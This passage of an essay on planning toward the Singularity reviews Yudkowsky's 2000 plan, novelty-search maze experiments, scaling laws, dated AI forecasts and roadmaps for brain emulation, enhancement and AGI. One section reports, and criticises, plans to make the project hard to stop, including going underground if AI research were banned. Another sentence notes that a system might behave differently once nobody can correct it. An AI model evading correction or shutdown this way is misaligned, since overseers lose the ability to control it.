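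Yudkowsky scheduled only the early work. He expected that volunteers could join the Flare project within a year, and that Aicore would do something impressive after two or three years and have a substantial number of users after about four. That left six years for everything from Flare Two to Elisson. He thought it pointless to schedule those steps because he would have to revise the dates completely. This was honest, but it meant that by 2006 a supporter could not have told whether the project was on course for 2010.

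### Comparing two actions

Yudkowsky also gave a method for choosing between actions. For each action, a planner lists the possible futures, multiplies the probability of each future by its value, and adds the results. In his example, action 1 has a 30% chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of leading to the Singularity. Action 2 lowers these chances to 20% and 45%.

To complete the example, let the Singularity be worth 1, let the war cost c, and let every other future be worth 0:

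- Action 1: 0.50 − 0.30c
- Action 2: 0.45 − 0.20c

Action 2 is better if 0.45 − 0.20c > 0.50 − 0.30c, which simplifies to c > 0.5. Someone who thinks the war would be more than half as bad as the Singularity would be good should accept a slightly lower chance of the Singularity to make the war less likely. If the war is exactly as bad as the Singularity is good, c is 1, so Action 1 is worth 0.20 and Action 2 is worth 0.25.

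The answer depends heavily on the probabilities. If action 2 gave a 40% chance of the Singularity instead of 45%, c would have to exceed 1, twice the earlier threshold. Nobody can estimate such chances to within five percentage points. Yudkowsky knew this and wrote that he had never used the arithmetic himself. He thought rough estimates were usually enough, and that if small changes in them reversed the answer, a planner should decide another way.

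He did use a lesson from the formula, that an action matters only through how it changes the probabilities. He argued that people who preferred a Singularity through uploading to one through AI still should not sabotage AI research, because a fight between supporters of uploading and supporters of AI would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and war more likely.

The example leaves out the possibility that the Singularity itself goes badly. If c is 1 and half of all possible Singularities would be as bad as the war, the average value of a Singularity is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, and the only reason to hurry towards one is to prevent the war. The plan did call for a safe goal system in Aicore Three, but Yudkowsky also wrote that, with nanotechnology so close, people could not be picky about what kind of Singularity they got. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) treated whether a greater-than-human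 mind would be benevolent as a separate design problem.

### The budget and the Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky estimated that the project needed about $100,000 to start and should have $300,000 available to be sure of lasting three years. This would pay for two full-time programmers, one working on Flare and the other, Yudkowsky himself, on Aicore. The project could also start with about $30,000 while seeking more money, or a few volunteers could work on it slowly in their spare time with no funding.

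Later stages would cost far more. He thought that about $10 million would pay for development teams and professional writers, and that $100 million to $1 billion should be enough to reach the Singularity. He warned that even the order of magnitude was a guess. He expected the money to come from charitable foundations and wealthy people in Silicon Valley. Venture capitalists would probably want to keep the software private, which would leave the project with ten paid developers instead of one paid developer and a thousand volunteers.

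According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000. Its official purpose was to create a "Friendly", self-improving AI. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky announced that the institute could accept tax-deductible donations, and it began accepting them in April 2001. It is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

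By September 2000, Yudkowsky had declared large parts of the plan obsolete. A notice at the top of the document says a better understanding of seed AI might make it possible to build one with fewer resources. The Institute now intended to have a private team develop the seed AI in three stages, without open-source development and perhaps without an AI industry. The original plan remained as a fallback. If the new approach was right, the Institute could skip years of intermediate products, but it would lose the income and users those products were supposed to bring.

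Work on Flare continued for a while after the rest of the plan had ended. KurzweilAI's *XML-based ‘Flare’ programming language project launched* (July 2001) reported that the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin would lead the project, and quoted Yudkowsky's complaint that existing tools for AI were inadequate. The Institute cancelled Flare in 2003.

Yudkowsky had also tried to make the project hard to stop. He most feared that a board of directors would lose its nerve just before the Institute ran Elisson, or would interfere with the design. He therefore wanted staff contracts that let the engineers leave together, and open-source code would let them take their work to another organisation. He also wanted the project to be ready to move abroad or go underground if a government banned AI research. These arrangements made some sense if nanotechnology was about to destroy the world, but they weakened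 the people most likely to object, which was dangerous if the engineers were wrong about the deadline or the AI. By 2023 Yudkowsky was publicly calling for a halt to advanced AI development.

### The plan against the four questions

**Would people recognise the goal?** They would almost certainly recognise it once a machine had invented nanotechnology in days and disabled the world's nuclear weapons, but by then it would be too late to object. The important decision came earlier, when the Institute had to choose whether to run Elisson on a supercomputer. The Plan to Singularity says only that Elisson would show some kind of progress that made its designers think it could reach the goal.

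**Could people reach each step from the one before?** The early steps were ambitious but conceivable, since programmers had already designed new languages and Lenat had built Eurisko. The largest gap lies between Aicore Three and Elisson. Yudkowsky wrote that the designers would "add the spark of creativity", without explaining how, and he admitted that this would require more genius than any earlier breakthrough. His supporters could still have worked productively for years before reaching that gap, whereas nobody could start Good's plan because its gap came at the beginning.

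**Would each step attract people and money?** Its ability to attract both was the plan's best feature. Programmers would use Flare and Aicore to save time, and companies to save money, whether or not they had heard of the Singularity. But an open-source project cannot force its users to upgrade, and as Yudkowsky recognised, they can copy the code and develop it in another direction. The Institute would therefore have had to persuade them at each release that the version closer to a seed AI was also the better product.

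Of the plan's steps, the self-optimizing compiler had the clearest test. An engineer could have it translate an old machine-code program into Flare, check whether programmers could read the result, translate it back, and compare its speed with the original's. Aicore Three could have had a similar test, in which it had to connect two modules whose authors had never met. Aicore One only had to do "something cool", which is so vague that a hopeful team could always claim to have done it.

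### What came about and what did not

Yudkowsky was right that software would be a natural subject for AI and that companies would pay for AI that helped write it. Programming became one of AI's main commercial uses, and *Introducing Plan A*, an essay from July 2026, mentions how quickly coding agents took over early that year. The companies that sell these tools also use them to develop their next AI systems, much as he hoped users of Aicore would.

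The tools came from a different kind of AI than Yudkowsky expected, though. He thought people would design the architecture of a mind and write many of its modules by hand. Today's coding systems are neural networks that learned mostly from enormous amounts of text and code. They also write in ordinary programming languages such as Python, so nobody needed Flare to build them.

This changed the order of the steps as well. Yudkowsky predicted that people would eventually do most everyday programming by telling an AI in plain language what they wanted. He wrote that there was "no way" this could happen before the self-optimizing compiler, because the programs would run too slowly. But people began programming this way without such a compiler, since neural networks can write ordinary programs that run at ordinary speed. By working backwards, Yudkowsky had found the steps that his own design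 needed, and he had treated some of them, including the compiler, as steps that any AI would need.

The plan's dates were also wrong. Nobody built a seed AI that reached greater-than-human intelligence by 2010, and the nanotechnological weapons that had set the deadline did not arrive either. The plan's argument for speed depended more on the date for nanotechnology than on the date for AI. With more time before nanotechnology, there would have been less reason to accept whatever kind of Singularity came first, or to protect the project from people who wanted to stop it.

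## How far ahead the steps can be set

Yudkowsky dated only the first four years of his plan, and even in those years he was preparing for a kind of AI that nobody went on to build. He may have guessed badly. It may also be impossible to work backwards from a goal as distant as the Singularity, because nobody can tell which inventions lead there until someone has made them.

### Steps that do not resemble the goal

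In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), the AI researchers Stanley and Lehman defend the second explanation. They argue that the steps to an ambitious goal seldom resemble it, so people who judge their work by its likeness to the goal will miss the inventions they need. The first electronic computers used vacuum tubes, for example, but the engineers who developed the tubes mostly wanted better radios and telephone lines. Modern AI also depended partly on technology developed for another purpose. In 2012, three researchers in Toronto revived interest in neural networks with an image-recognition program trained on two graphics cards made for video games. Someone planning how to develop AI in 1990 would have been unlikely to fund better graphics for video games.

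The idea came from Picbreeder, a website where users "bred" pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. Stanley said in an announcement by UCF, his university at the time, that the most impressive pictures were almost never what their breeders had set out to make. He then tried to breed some of the same pictures with a program that rewarded images for resembling the target. In workshop slides, he called the results terrible, even after 30,000 generations. The ancestors of a picture of a skull had not looked like a skull, and users had kept them because they were interesting for other reasons.

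### The maze experiments

In a more controlled test, Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved simulated robots to get through a maze. A small neural network steered each robot, using sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the goal. The program let each robot move for a fixed time, scored it, and bred the next robots from those with the highest scores. Only the scoring differed between methods:

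- In the search for the objective, a robot scored more the closer it stopped to the goal.
- In the search for novelty, it scored more the further it stopped from where other robots had stopped. The score was ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ), the average distance from robot x to its k nearest neighbours among current robots and an archive of earlier ones.
- As a control, the program gave out scores at random.

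The program checked whether any robot had reached the goal, but in the novelty search it gave no reward for getting close.

| Maze | Runs per method | Solved by novelty | Solved by objective | Solved by random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard | 40 | 39 | 3 | 4 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 100 | 5 | 2 | – |

In the medium maze, the search for novelty needed 18,274 trials on average, while the search for the objective needed 56,334. The hard maze had dead ends close to the goal, and the real route first led away from it. Robots that entered a dead end scored well for closeness to the goal, so the program kept breeding more of them. Under the novelty score, robots that entered a dead end no longer scored well once enough others had been there.

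The hard maze shows that a sensible-looking measure of progress can be as useless as random scores. But Lehman and Stanley designed the maze to be deceptive, so we can't infer from it how often research is like that. They measured closeness in a straight line, through the walls. A score based on distance along the corridors would have led the robots out, but calculating it would have required a map. Researchers have no such map, but they can reason about where obstacles are likely to be.

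Novelty search also has limits. A successful run in the hard maze took about 35,000 trials, which is easy in a simulation, but no laboratory could build 35,000 kinds of seed AI. And when the robots could wander off into empty space, they found endless new places to stop and almost never solved the maze. Research is open to the same problem, because a result can easily be new and lead nowhere. Lehman and Stanley warn that novelty search does not solve every problem.

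They also discuss the alternative of setting a series of easier objectives that lead up to the hard one. Working backwards is meant to produce such a series. They write that this can succeed, but someone has to identify the right steps first, which may be impossible for an ambitious goal. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, another of their papers, makes the general claim that the more ambitious an objective is, the less informative a measure of closeness to it becomes.

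So the objection is stronger for more distant goals and doesn't apply to near ones. When President Kennedy set the goal of a moon landing in 1961, engineers were already testing the engine that would power the rocket's first stage. Nobody has anything comparable for the last step of a plan for the Singularity.

### Where innovations came from

Two American studies from the late 1960s tried to measure how much directed research contributes to real technologies, and they reached opposite conclusions. *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, used teams of specialists to compare 20 military systems, including missiles, torpedoes and a transport aircraft, with the older equipment they replaced. The teams traced the improvements back to 710 "events", each consisting of a new idea and the first work to test it, and looked only at events after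 the Second World War.

Directed research produced far more of the events than undirected research. More than 85% of the technological events happened after a group working on applications had defined the problem. Only two of the 710 events came from basic research with no practical purpose.

The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) examined the research behind five innovations: magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a chemistry technique). It followed some lines of research back to the 1850s. It classed about 70% of the events it traced as "nonmission" research, done for the sake of knowledge, and found that this work peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. It concluded that all five innovations originated in nonmission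 research.

Hindsight's time limit explains part of the disagreement. It would have excluded the 1895 work in crystal chemistry that starts the history of ferrites in TRACES. But Hindsight's events become rarer towards the start of its period, so a longer period might not have changed its result much. The studies also differed in subject, since most of the Hindsight systems were improved versions of existing weapons, while TRACES covered new civilian technologies and stopped counting once each had appeared. Improving a missile after its first version is mostly engineering, so Hindsight was bound to find more engineering than TRACES did.

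Each sponsor also had a stake in the answer, since the Defense Department wanted to know whether its research was worth the money and the National Science Foundation existed to fund basic science. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, accuses the foundation of using very unscientific studies to discredit its rival. Both groups started from technologies that worked, so neither could measure how often directed research fails.

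The findings can be reconciled. Even the Hindsight report acknowledges that people who wanted a smaller amplifier could hardly have invented the transistor without knowing wave mechanics. Directed effort seems to work well in the last ten or twenty years before an innovation, once someone can state the problem, and it draws on knowledge that other people gathered for other reasons. The proportions of directed and undirected research probably differ between fields. Kash, in *The Sources of Commercial Technological Innovation*, considers research central to drugs and chemicals but marginal to some other technologies, and thinks its role changes as a technology ages.

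Even within those twenty years, planners may be unable to specify the technology they will need. *Project Hindsight* (Sherwin and Isenson, 1967) found that only 10% of the innovations behind the newer systems existed when engineers designed the older ones, 10 to 20 years before. A planner at that time could have described the missile that the armed forces wanted, but could not have listed its parts.

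Even when development began, it was often too early to list every step. For the Lance missile, 41% of the events came after development had begun, and for Minuteman II, 60% did. The Defense Department had started work on Lance and at least two other systems after being wrongly assured that the necessary knowledge was available. The engineers had extrapolated from experience, and they had to extrapolate further for more advanced systems.

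### Planning up to the limit of prediction

Vinge's sense of the Singularity leads to another objection. If all our models fail when superhuman minds appear, nobody can plan for what comes after.

A plan that covers only how to get to the Singularity can reasonably stop at the threshold. The designers of a seed AI have to predict whether it will improve itself, but they can leave the next century to whoever is there. Deciding whether to cross the threshold, however, depends on what lies beyond it. If a catastrophe would be as bad as a good outcome would be good, crossing makes sense only when the good outcome is more likely. If Vinge is strictly right, nobody can estimate that chance, and a planner could complete every step without knowing whether crossing the threshold was a mistake.

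The strict version is open to doubt. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects the idea that future minds would be as far beyond our understanding as we are beyond a dog's. Above a fairly low threshold, any computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. He infers that people could follow a history made by superhuman minds, but only extremely slowly. That would be of little help to planners, who need to know what will happen in advance.

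Yudkowsky has often pointed out that a weak chess player can't predict a strong program's moves but can predict that it will win, because the player knows the program's goal. Likewise, people might foresee roughly where a superhuman AI would take the world if they knew its goals. A plan can include research on those goals, using weaker systems, well before AI becomes superhuman. The research might still be misleading, since a system could behave differently once nobody can correct it.

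### What scaling laws made predictable

One part of AI development did become predictable years in advance, or at least a few orders of magnitude in advance. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's loss falls smoothly as its developers use more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. A common form of the law is

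L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where C is the computing power used in training, b is negative, and c is the loss that no amount of computing would remove. Developers train several small models, fit a, b and c to the results, and read off the loss of a much larger one.

The returns diminish steeply. Kaplan and colleagues left out c and estimated b at about −0.05. On that estimate, using ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89, an 11% reduction. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much computing power.

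OpenAI used this method for GPT-4, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after the main run started, its researchers accurately predicted the model's final loss on a body of code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. They also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. A company could therefore order chips and set a budget with a good idea of the final loss. In terms of the maze, the loss was a measure of progress that did not lead into a dead end, at least over the range tested.

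Even this law needed correcting. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most additional computing power on larger models, with relatively little extra text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Companies that followed the first law had therefore spent two years making models too big for their computing budgets. Chinchilla, the model trained to test the new finding, outperformed the earlier Gopher with a quarter of the parameters and the same computing budget.

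Predicting a model's loss is also not enough to predict what the model will be able to do. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed earlier results and found that performance on specific tasks followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. The rest included tasks where performance jumped, levelled off or got worse.

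Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found that its results follow an S-shaped curve with a ceiling, and they successfully predicted the outcome of a large run from its early part. But different training recipes had different ceilings, and some that looked better in small trials ended up worse in large ones, so a developer who kept the early leader would have made the same mistake as the robots in the hard maze.

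Scaling laws help to schedule further scaling of an existing method. They did not predict when someone would find the next method, and each new method needs its own scaling curve.

### The record of dated targets

People have set dates for the Singularity anyway. In 2006, Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". The New Atlantis reported that in 2009 he said seven years were left, with the caveat that the original estimate was ten years "if we really tried". He asked the audience for money and C++ programmers. The date passed in 2016, but the caveat lets him answer that people did not try hard enough. Setting a conditional target is reasonable if the forecaster specifies how many people and how much money count as trying, but Goertzel did not.

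Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and whether one already has depends on which version of the test we choose. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires two-hour interviews, which are much harder to pass.

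Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the Singularity is too far off to check, so readers have looked at his nearer predictions. Burkhardt, in *The Trajectory to the "Technological Singularity"*, counts 147 of them and notes that most are not direct steps towards the Singularity. They describe side effects of progress, so he could get many of them right without the Singularity coming any closer.

Ray Kurzweil's predictions show how quickly detailed forecasts lose accuracy as they reach further ahead. In a 1999 book, he made predictions for both 2009 and 2019. Volunteers recruited by the researcher Stuart Armstrong later graded them, and Armstrong reported in 2020 that more than half of the 2019 predictions were false, a considerably worse result than for 2009.

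The AI Futures Project has, unusually, graded its own forecast. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, has AI systems overtaking the best human programmers in March 2027 and superintelligence following by the end of that year. Early in 2026, the project compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with events. It found that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule, but measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario predicted that AI agents would fix 85% of one set of real software bugs by mid-2025, and the best standard scores that August were about 75%.

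If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the 23 months to superhuman programming would become about 35 (23 ÷ 0.65), moving the date to about March 2028. This is a small error compared with Goertzel's or Yudkowsky's, but the test was much easier. It covered less than a year, the forecasters graded their own predictions, and the part of the scenario where AI speeds up its own development was still to come. They had warned that everything after 2026 was less well grounded, yet they described 2027 month by month and the earlier years in much larger steps. That suits a story in which events speed up, but a plan written this way would give the most detail about the period the planner is least able to predict.

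Sceptics have also forecast badly. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), Aaronson wrote that if forced "at gunpoint" to guess, he would say human-level AI was many centuries or millennia away, which few people in the field would now defend. Yudkowsky objected in a comment that a hard problem feels distant to anyone who doesn't know how to solve it, whether the solution is five years away or a hundred. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903.

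### How much detail each step needs

The more steps a plan sets in advance, the less likely they are all to be right. Yudkowsky's plan had seven main products, from Flare to Elisson. If each had an independent 80% chance of being the right next step, the chance that the first two were both right would be 0.8² = 0.64, and the chance that all seven were right would be 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21. Careful work on the seventh product would then probably have been wasted.

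A planner should therefore decide how much detail to give a step by counting the unsolved problems it still faces, and treat the number of years only as a rough guide. If people already know how to make every part, or have tried a small version whose results can be used to predict how the large one will perform, the step can have a deadline, a budget and an exact test. OpenAI's milestones for 2026 and 2028, discussed later, are about as far ahead as anyone has tried to fix such dates for AI research. Even for steps that are this well understood, the Hindsight teams recommended building a prototype before agreeing a fixed price. The US Navy had done this with two sea mines, starting production only after a prototype had worked.

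After the first part that nobody knows how to make, the plan should state what is required and leave the design open, as the chip industry's roadmap did with its red entries. Yudkowsky could have asked for "an AI that makes an unfamiliar program faster without breaking it" instead of a compiler that translated everything into Flare. That requirement would still have applied after the change to neural networks, which made the compiler irrelevant. Steps this far ahead should have a range of dates and preferably more than one possible route.

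When nobody can answer a question, Aaronson suggests working in the meantime on an easier one that people will probably have to answer first. A step that several routes share is a safer choice than one that only one design needs, and it makes sense to redraw the rest of the list after each step is completed.

Some of the money should also go to people who disagree with the plan. The Hindsight teams examined important scientific contributions from outside the recognised experts in a field. In the cases they sampled, the researcher's peers had doubted the approach, and the researcher had left and found another sponsor. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering concluded that every field needs several independent sources of funding, which a plan with a single budget would take away.

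The final steps need hardly any technical detail, except for the conditions for crossing the threshold. These should be exact long before anyone reaches it, because whoever gets there first will have a strong incentive to interpret vague conditions in their own favour.

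## Choosing between artificial intelligence, brain emulation and enhancement

A planner who wants to create greater-than-human intelligence has to choose an approach. Programmers can build an AI from scratch, neuroscientists can try to copy a human brain into a computer, and doctors and engineers can try to improve living brains. Molecular nanotechnology could provide better computers, scanners and implants, though it would not produce a mind by itself. Between 1993 and 2012, specialists published a roadmap or a list of projects for each of these fields, and enough time has passed to check how those plans have fared.

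### Whole brain emulation

The roadmap for brain emulation has the clearest steps. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, divided the task into scanning a brain, translating the scan into a software model, and running the model on a computer. They argued that researchers could do this without understanding how a brain produces intelligence. Researchers would need a list of the brain's parts and the rules for how each part responds to the others, much as a programmer can imitate an old computer in software without understanding every program that runs on it.

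Brain emulation works only if some of the detail in a brain doesn't matter. The voltages in an old computer fluctuate slightly, but software that imitates the computer can ignore the fluctuations and track only the ones and zeros. Sandberg and Bostrom called this "scale separation" and wrote that emulation would be infeasible if brains lacked it. In an informal poll at a workshop in Oxford in 2007, most experts put the necessary level of detail somewhere between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them. They thought this would require scanning at a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. A scan of a 1.4-litre brain would then contain about 10²¹ points.

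The early work on the roadmap is meant to show whether emulation is possible. Researchers start with nervous tissue they already understand and check whether their scans and models agree with it. They find out how much detail an emulation needs, show that they can tell what a neuron does from an image of it, and build an automated pipeline that turns a piece of tissue into a simulation. They then emulate a simple worm, an insect or snail, a mouse, a larger mammal and finally a human. The insect allows a particularly good test, because researchers could train it before scanning it and see whether the emulation had kept the training.

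Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reviewed progress in five species:

| Animal | Neurons (approximate) | Most complete wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system, about ten times | About 50% |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | About 80% |
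| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³, with about 120,000 neurons | About a million |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³, with about 16,000 neurons | A tiny region |

The largest complete neural map covers a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons. The mapped human sample is about 0.00007% of a brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its neurons.

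The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. To map a human brain for $10 billion, researchers would have to cut the cost per neuron by another factor of 860. The cost has halved about every 5.3 years since 1986, and at that rate the reduction would take another 52 years. This is only a rough estimate. Mammalian neurons are harder to trace than fish neurons, but AI has recently cut some of the main errors in automatic tracing by a factor of ten or more.

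A complete map isn't enough either. Biologists have had one for the worm for nearly forty years, and their models reproduce some of its behaviour, but nobody has produced a validated emulation. The map shows which neurons connect, but it contains much less information about how strong the connections are or how the worm's chemistry changes them.

Zanichelli and colleagues also require an emulation to behave like the original for the same internal reasons, while a simulation only has to produce the same outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. If we asked it about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make one up.

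They recommend recording the activity, wiring and molecules of the same individual worm, fish or fly. Researchers could use these data to learn to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure. They would need to do this for mammals, because nobody is likely to record every neuron in a living mammal's brain in the foreseeable future. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, by the same estimate. A group at Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes such research, is revising the 2008 roadmap.

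### Enhanced people

Vinge's 1993 paper is the nearest thing to a roadmap for enhancement, although he listed the projects he proposed in only a loose order and without dates. He called this route "intelligence amplification" and thought it would probably be much easier than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest design problems in humans.

The easiest projects needed only ordinary computers. Besides the chess teams and portable interfaces, Vinge suggested programs that let people guide a computer's search for solutions, tools for artists, and software that helps groups work as a unit. He expected the Internet to advance faster than anything else on the list. Companies have since built all of these in some form.

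The chess teams show a limit to this approach. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters, partly because they were good at deciding which program to trust. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. The advantage of pairing a person with a computer may shrink in other fields too as AI improves.

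Vinge's other projects involved the body. They included artificial limbs that connect to nerves, which people would buy anyway, and low-speed links to the brain. He thought even 100 bits per second would greatly help people who had trouble communicating after a stroke. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place a huge number of electrodes very precisely. He also proposed connecting animal embryos to computers while their brains were still forming, so that the brains could grow around the connection.

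Surgeons have implanted the slower kind of link in a small number of people. Neuralink, Musk's implant company, had 21 people in its trials by January 2026. Most are paralysed, and they use the implant to control a cursor or other devices by intending to move. The first participant reached about 8 bits per second on a cursor task, while the company's engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse. In another trial, at the University of California, Davis, a man who had largely lost his speech to motor neurone disease used 256 electrodes to produce about 32 words per minute, compared with about 160 in normal conversation, and 97.5% of his words were correct.

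Brain implants have produced remarkable results for patients, but they restore abilities that healthy people already have. It is also unclear whether a faster link between brain and computer would make a healthy person more intelligent. The biologists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour, from typing to playing video games, conveys only about 10 bits per second, although the eyes take in vastly more. If the speed of thought is the bottleneck, a faster connection would add little.

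Stimulant drugs such as modafinil and methylphenidate produce small average improvements on some mental tests in healthy adults, but they would not bring anyone close to greater-than-human intelligence.

Genetic selection could have larger effects, but slowly. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation can already have a company compare their embryos, and in 2025 the American companies Nucleus Genomics and Herasight were openly offering comparisons that included predicted IQ. The expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring embryo is roughly

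15 × √(R²/2) × Eₙ

where 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the genetic score explains, and Eₙ is how many standard deviations the best of n embryos lies above the average on that score. The 2 is there because siblings differ in only about half of the genetic variation found in the population. If the score explains 5% of the variation and there are ten embryos, the gain is 15 × √0.025 × 1.54 ≈ 3.6 points. A hundred embryos would raise it to only 5.9. A score that explained 15% would give 6.3 points with ten embryos. In practice the gains are probably smaller, since such scores tend to predict differences between siblings less well than differences between families.

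Repeated selection would have a much larger effect. If biologists could turn an embryo's cells into eggs and sperm, they could breed several generations in a laboratory before any child was born. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2014 that choosing the best of ten embryos for five generations could add up to 65 IQ points. They assumed far better genetic predictions than anyone can make now. Biologists have also made working eggs and sperm this way in mice but not in people. Editing an embryo is difficult too, because thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence and most have tiny effects.

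### Molecular nanotechnology as a tool

Battelle and Foresight Nanotech Institute's *Productive Nanosystems* (2007) is a roadmap for machines that build things with atomic precision. Living cells already contain such machines. Ribosomes, for example, assemble proteins by joining amino acids in the order a gene specifies.

The roadmap has three "horizons". In the first, researchers use ribosomes, self-assembling DNA and proteins, and microscope tips that move atoms to make sensors, drugs and the first artificial machines of this kind. In the second, those machines work in liquids and build with metals, ceramics and semiconductors. In the third, they work together like factory equipment and make large products, including artificial organs and laptops that perform 10¹⁸ calculations per second. The tools from each horizon help build the next.

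Battelle and Foresight Nanotech Institute also faced the problem of who would pay for such a long programme. They wanted intermediate milestones that brought benefits of their own, and suggested starting with sensors, catalysts, computer parts and medicines, because these can be valuable even in tiny quantities. Solar panels and building materials, by contrast, would have to be cheap by the tonne.

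Some of the technology in the roadmap's first horizon now exists. In 2013, David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester built a molecule that joins amino acids in a set order, as a ribosome does, though it took hours to attach each one. Biochemists can now use AI to design new proteins, which makes one of the roadmap's main building materials far easier to work with. No one has built anything like the factories of the third horizon. According to the roadmap, continuing Moore's law would also require atomic precision within about 15 years, but that date has passed and chipmakers still use lithography, which does not place individual atoms.

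Better nanotechnology would still help with the other routes. Sandberg and Bostrom report a suggestion by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas that tiny devices inside a living brain could scan it without destroying it, whereas current methods require slicing a dead brain. Faster computers would help both emulation and AI. But people have made large advances in AI, microscopy and implants without advanced nanotechnology, so a planner should treat it as a possible shortcut and not make any step depend on it.

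### AI from scratch

The emulation roadmap at least had an existing object to copy, the brain. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle the wide range of problems that people can, but AI researchers disagreed about both where to start and what would count as success. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) therefore sets a goal without prescribing a route to it. The goal is to pass a test by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, in which machines must be able to learn to do most of the jobs that people do for pay.

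The steps follow the order in which children develop. A system would learn unfamiliar video games, attend a virtual or real preschool, work through a school reading course, understand stories and scenes, and study in a high-school class. A robot would also take a test based on a remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. It would have to enter a stranger's house, find the kitchen and make coffee to the householder's taste.

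Adams and colleagues knew that someone could pass a list of tests by bundling a separate program for each one, so they wanted broad tasks in settings the developers had not seen, such as any ordinary preschool. They proposed measuring progress by the share of human abilities that a system could demonstrate in several scenarios. At 50% its makers could claim very substantial progress, and at 90% they could say they were almost there. These percentages depend on how finely we divide the abilities, and the last 10% could take longer than the first 90%. Adams and colleagues accepted that the measure was not rigorous. They also repeated a warning that a design which meets some of the requirements might be impossible to extend to the rest, the same danger as the dead ends in the maze experiments.

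AI did not develop in the order shown on the map. In 2023, GPT-4 earned high marks in many of the advanced exams that American high-school students take, while most ten-year-olds were still far better than any robot at making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. In 2025, a robot from the company Physical Intelligence could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not seen before, but it often made mistakes. High exam marks are not enough to pass the school scenario, because the system must also get on with classmates and understand what they are thinking. Even so, a planner who had insisted on preschool first might have rejected the methods that led to the strongest AI systems.

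Adams and colleagues were therefore sensible to leave the route open. Their goal has also held up better than their intermediate steps, because we can still ask how much paid work AI can do, whatever its design.

### Speed, money and the order of arrival

Goertzel, who co-wrote the AGI map, has argued for AI mainly because it is quicker to work on. Programmers can test an idea on existing computers, while progress in biology and nanotechnology depends on laboratory work and new instruments. Training the largest models now takes enormous data centres, which weakens this point somewhat, but developers can still try a new method on a small model in days. A brain map takes years. A child selected as an embryo in 2026 would probably not start a research career before 2050, by which time a company that releases two AI models a year would have released about fifty.

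AI also has customers at nearly every step. Implants and embryo selection have some, because patients want to recover lost abilities and parents already pay for fertility treatment. Emulation has the weakest incentives. Sandberg and Bostrom sorted the technologies it needs by who would pay for them. Computer companies would develop faster hardware anyway, and research grants would pay for better microscopes and models of neurons. Hardly anyone outside emulation research had a reason to develop ways to handle huge numbers of tissue samples or automatically identify every type of cell and connection. Sandberg and Bostrom thought large investors might become interested once emulation looked likely to work. That money could quickly buy more scanners and computers, but it would do less to fill gaps in the understanding of neurons.

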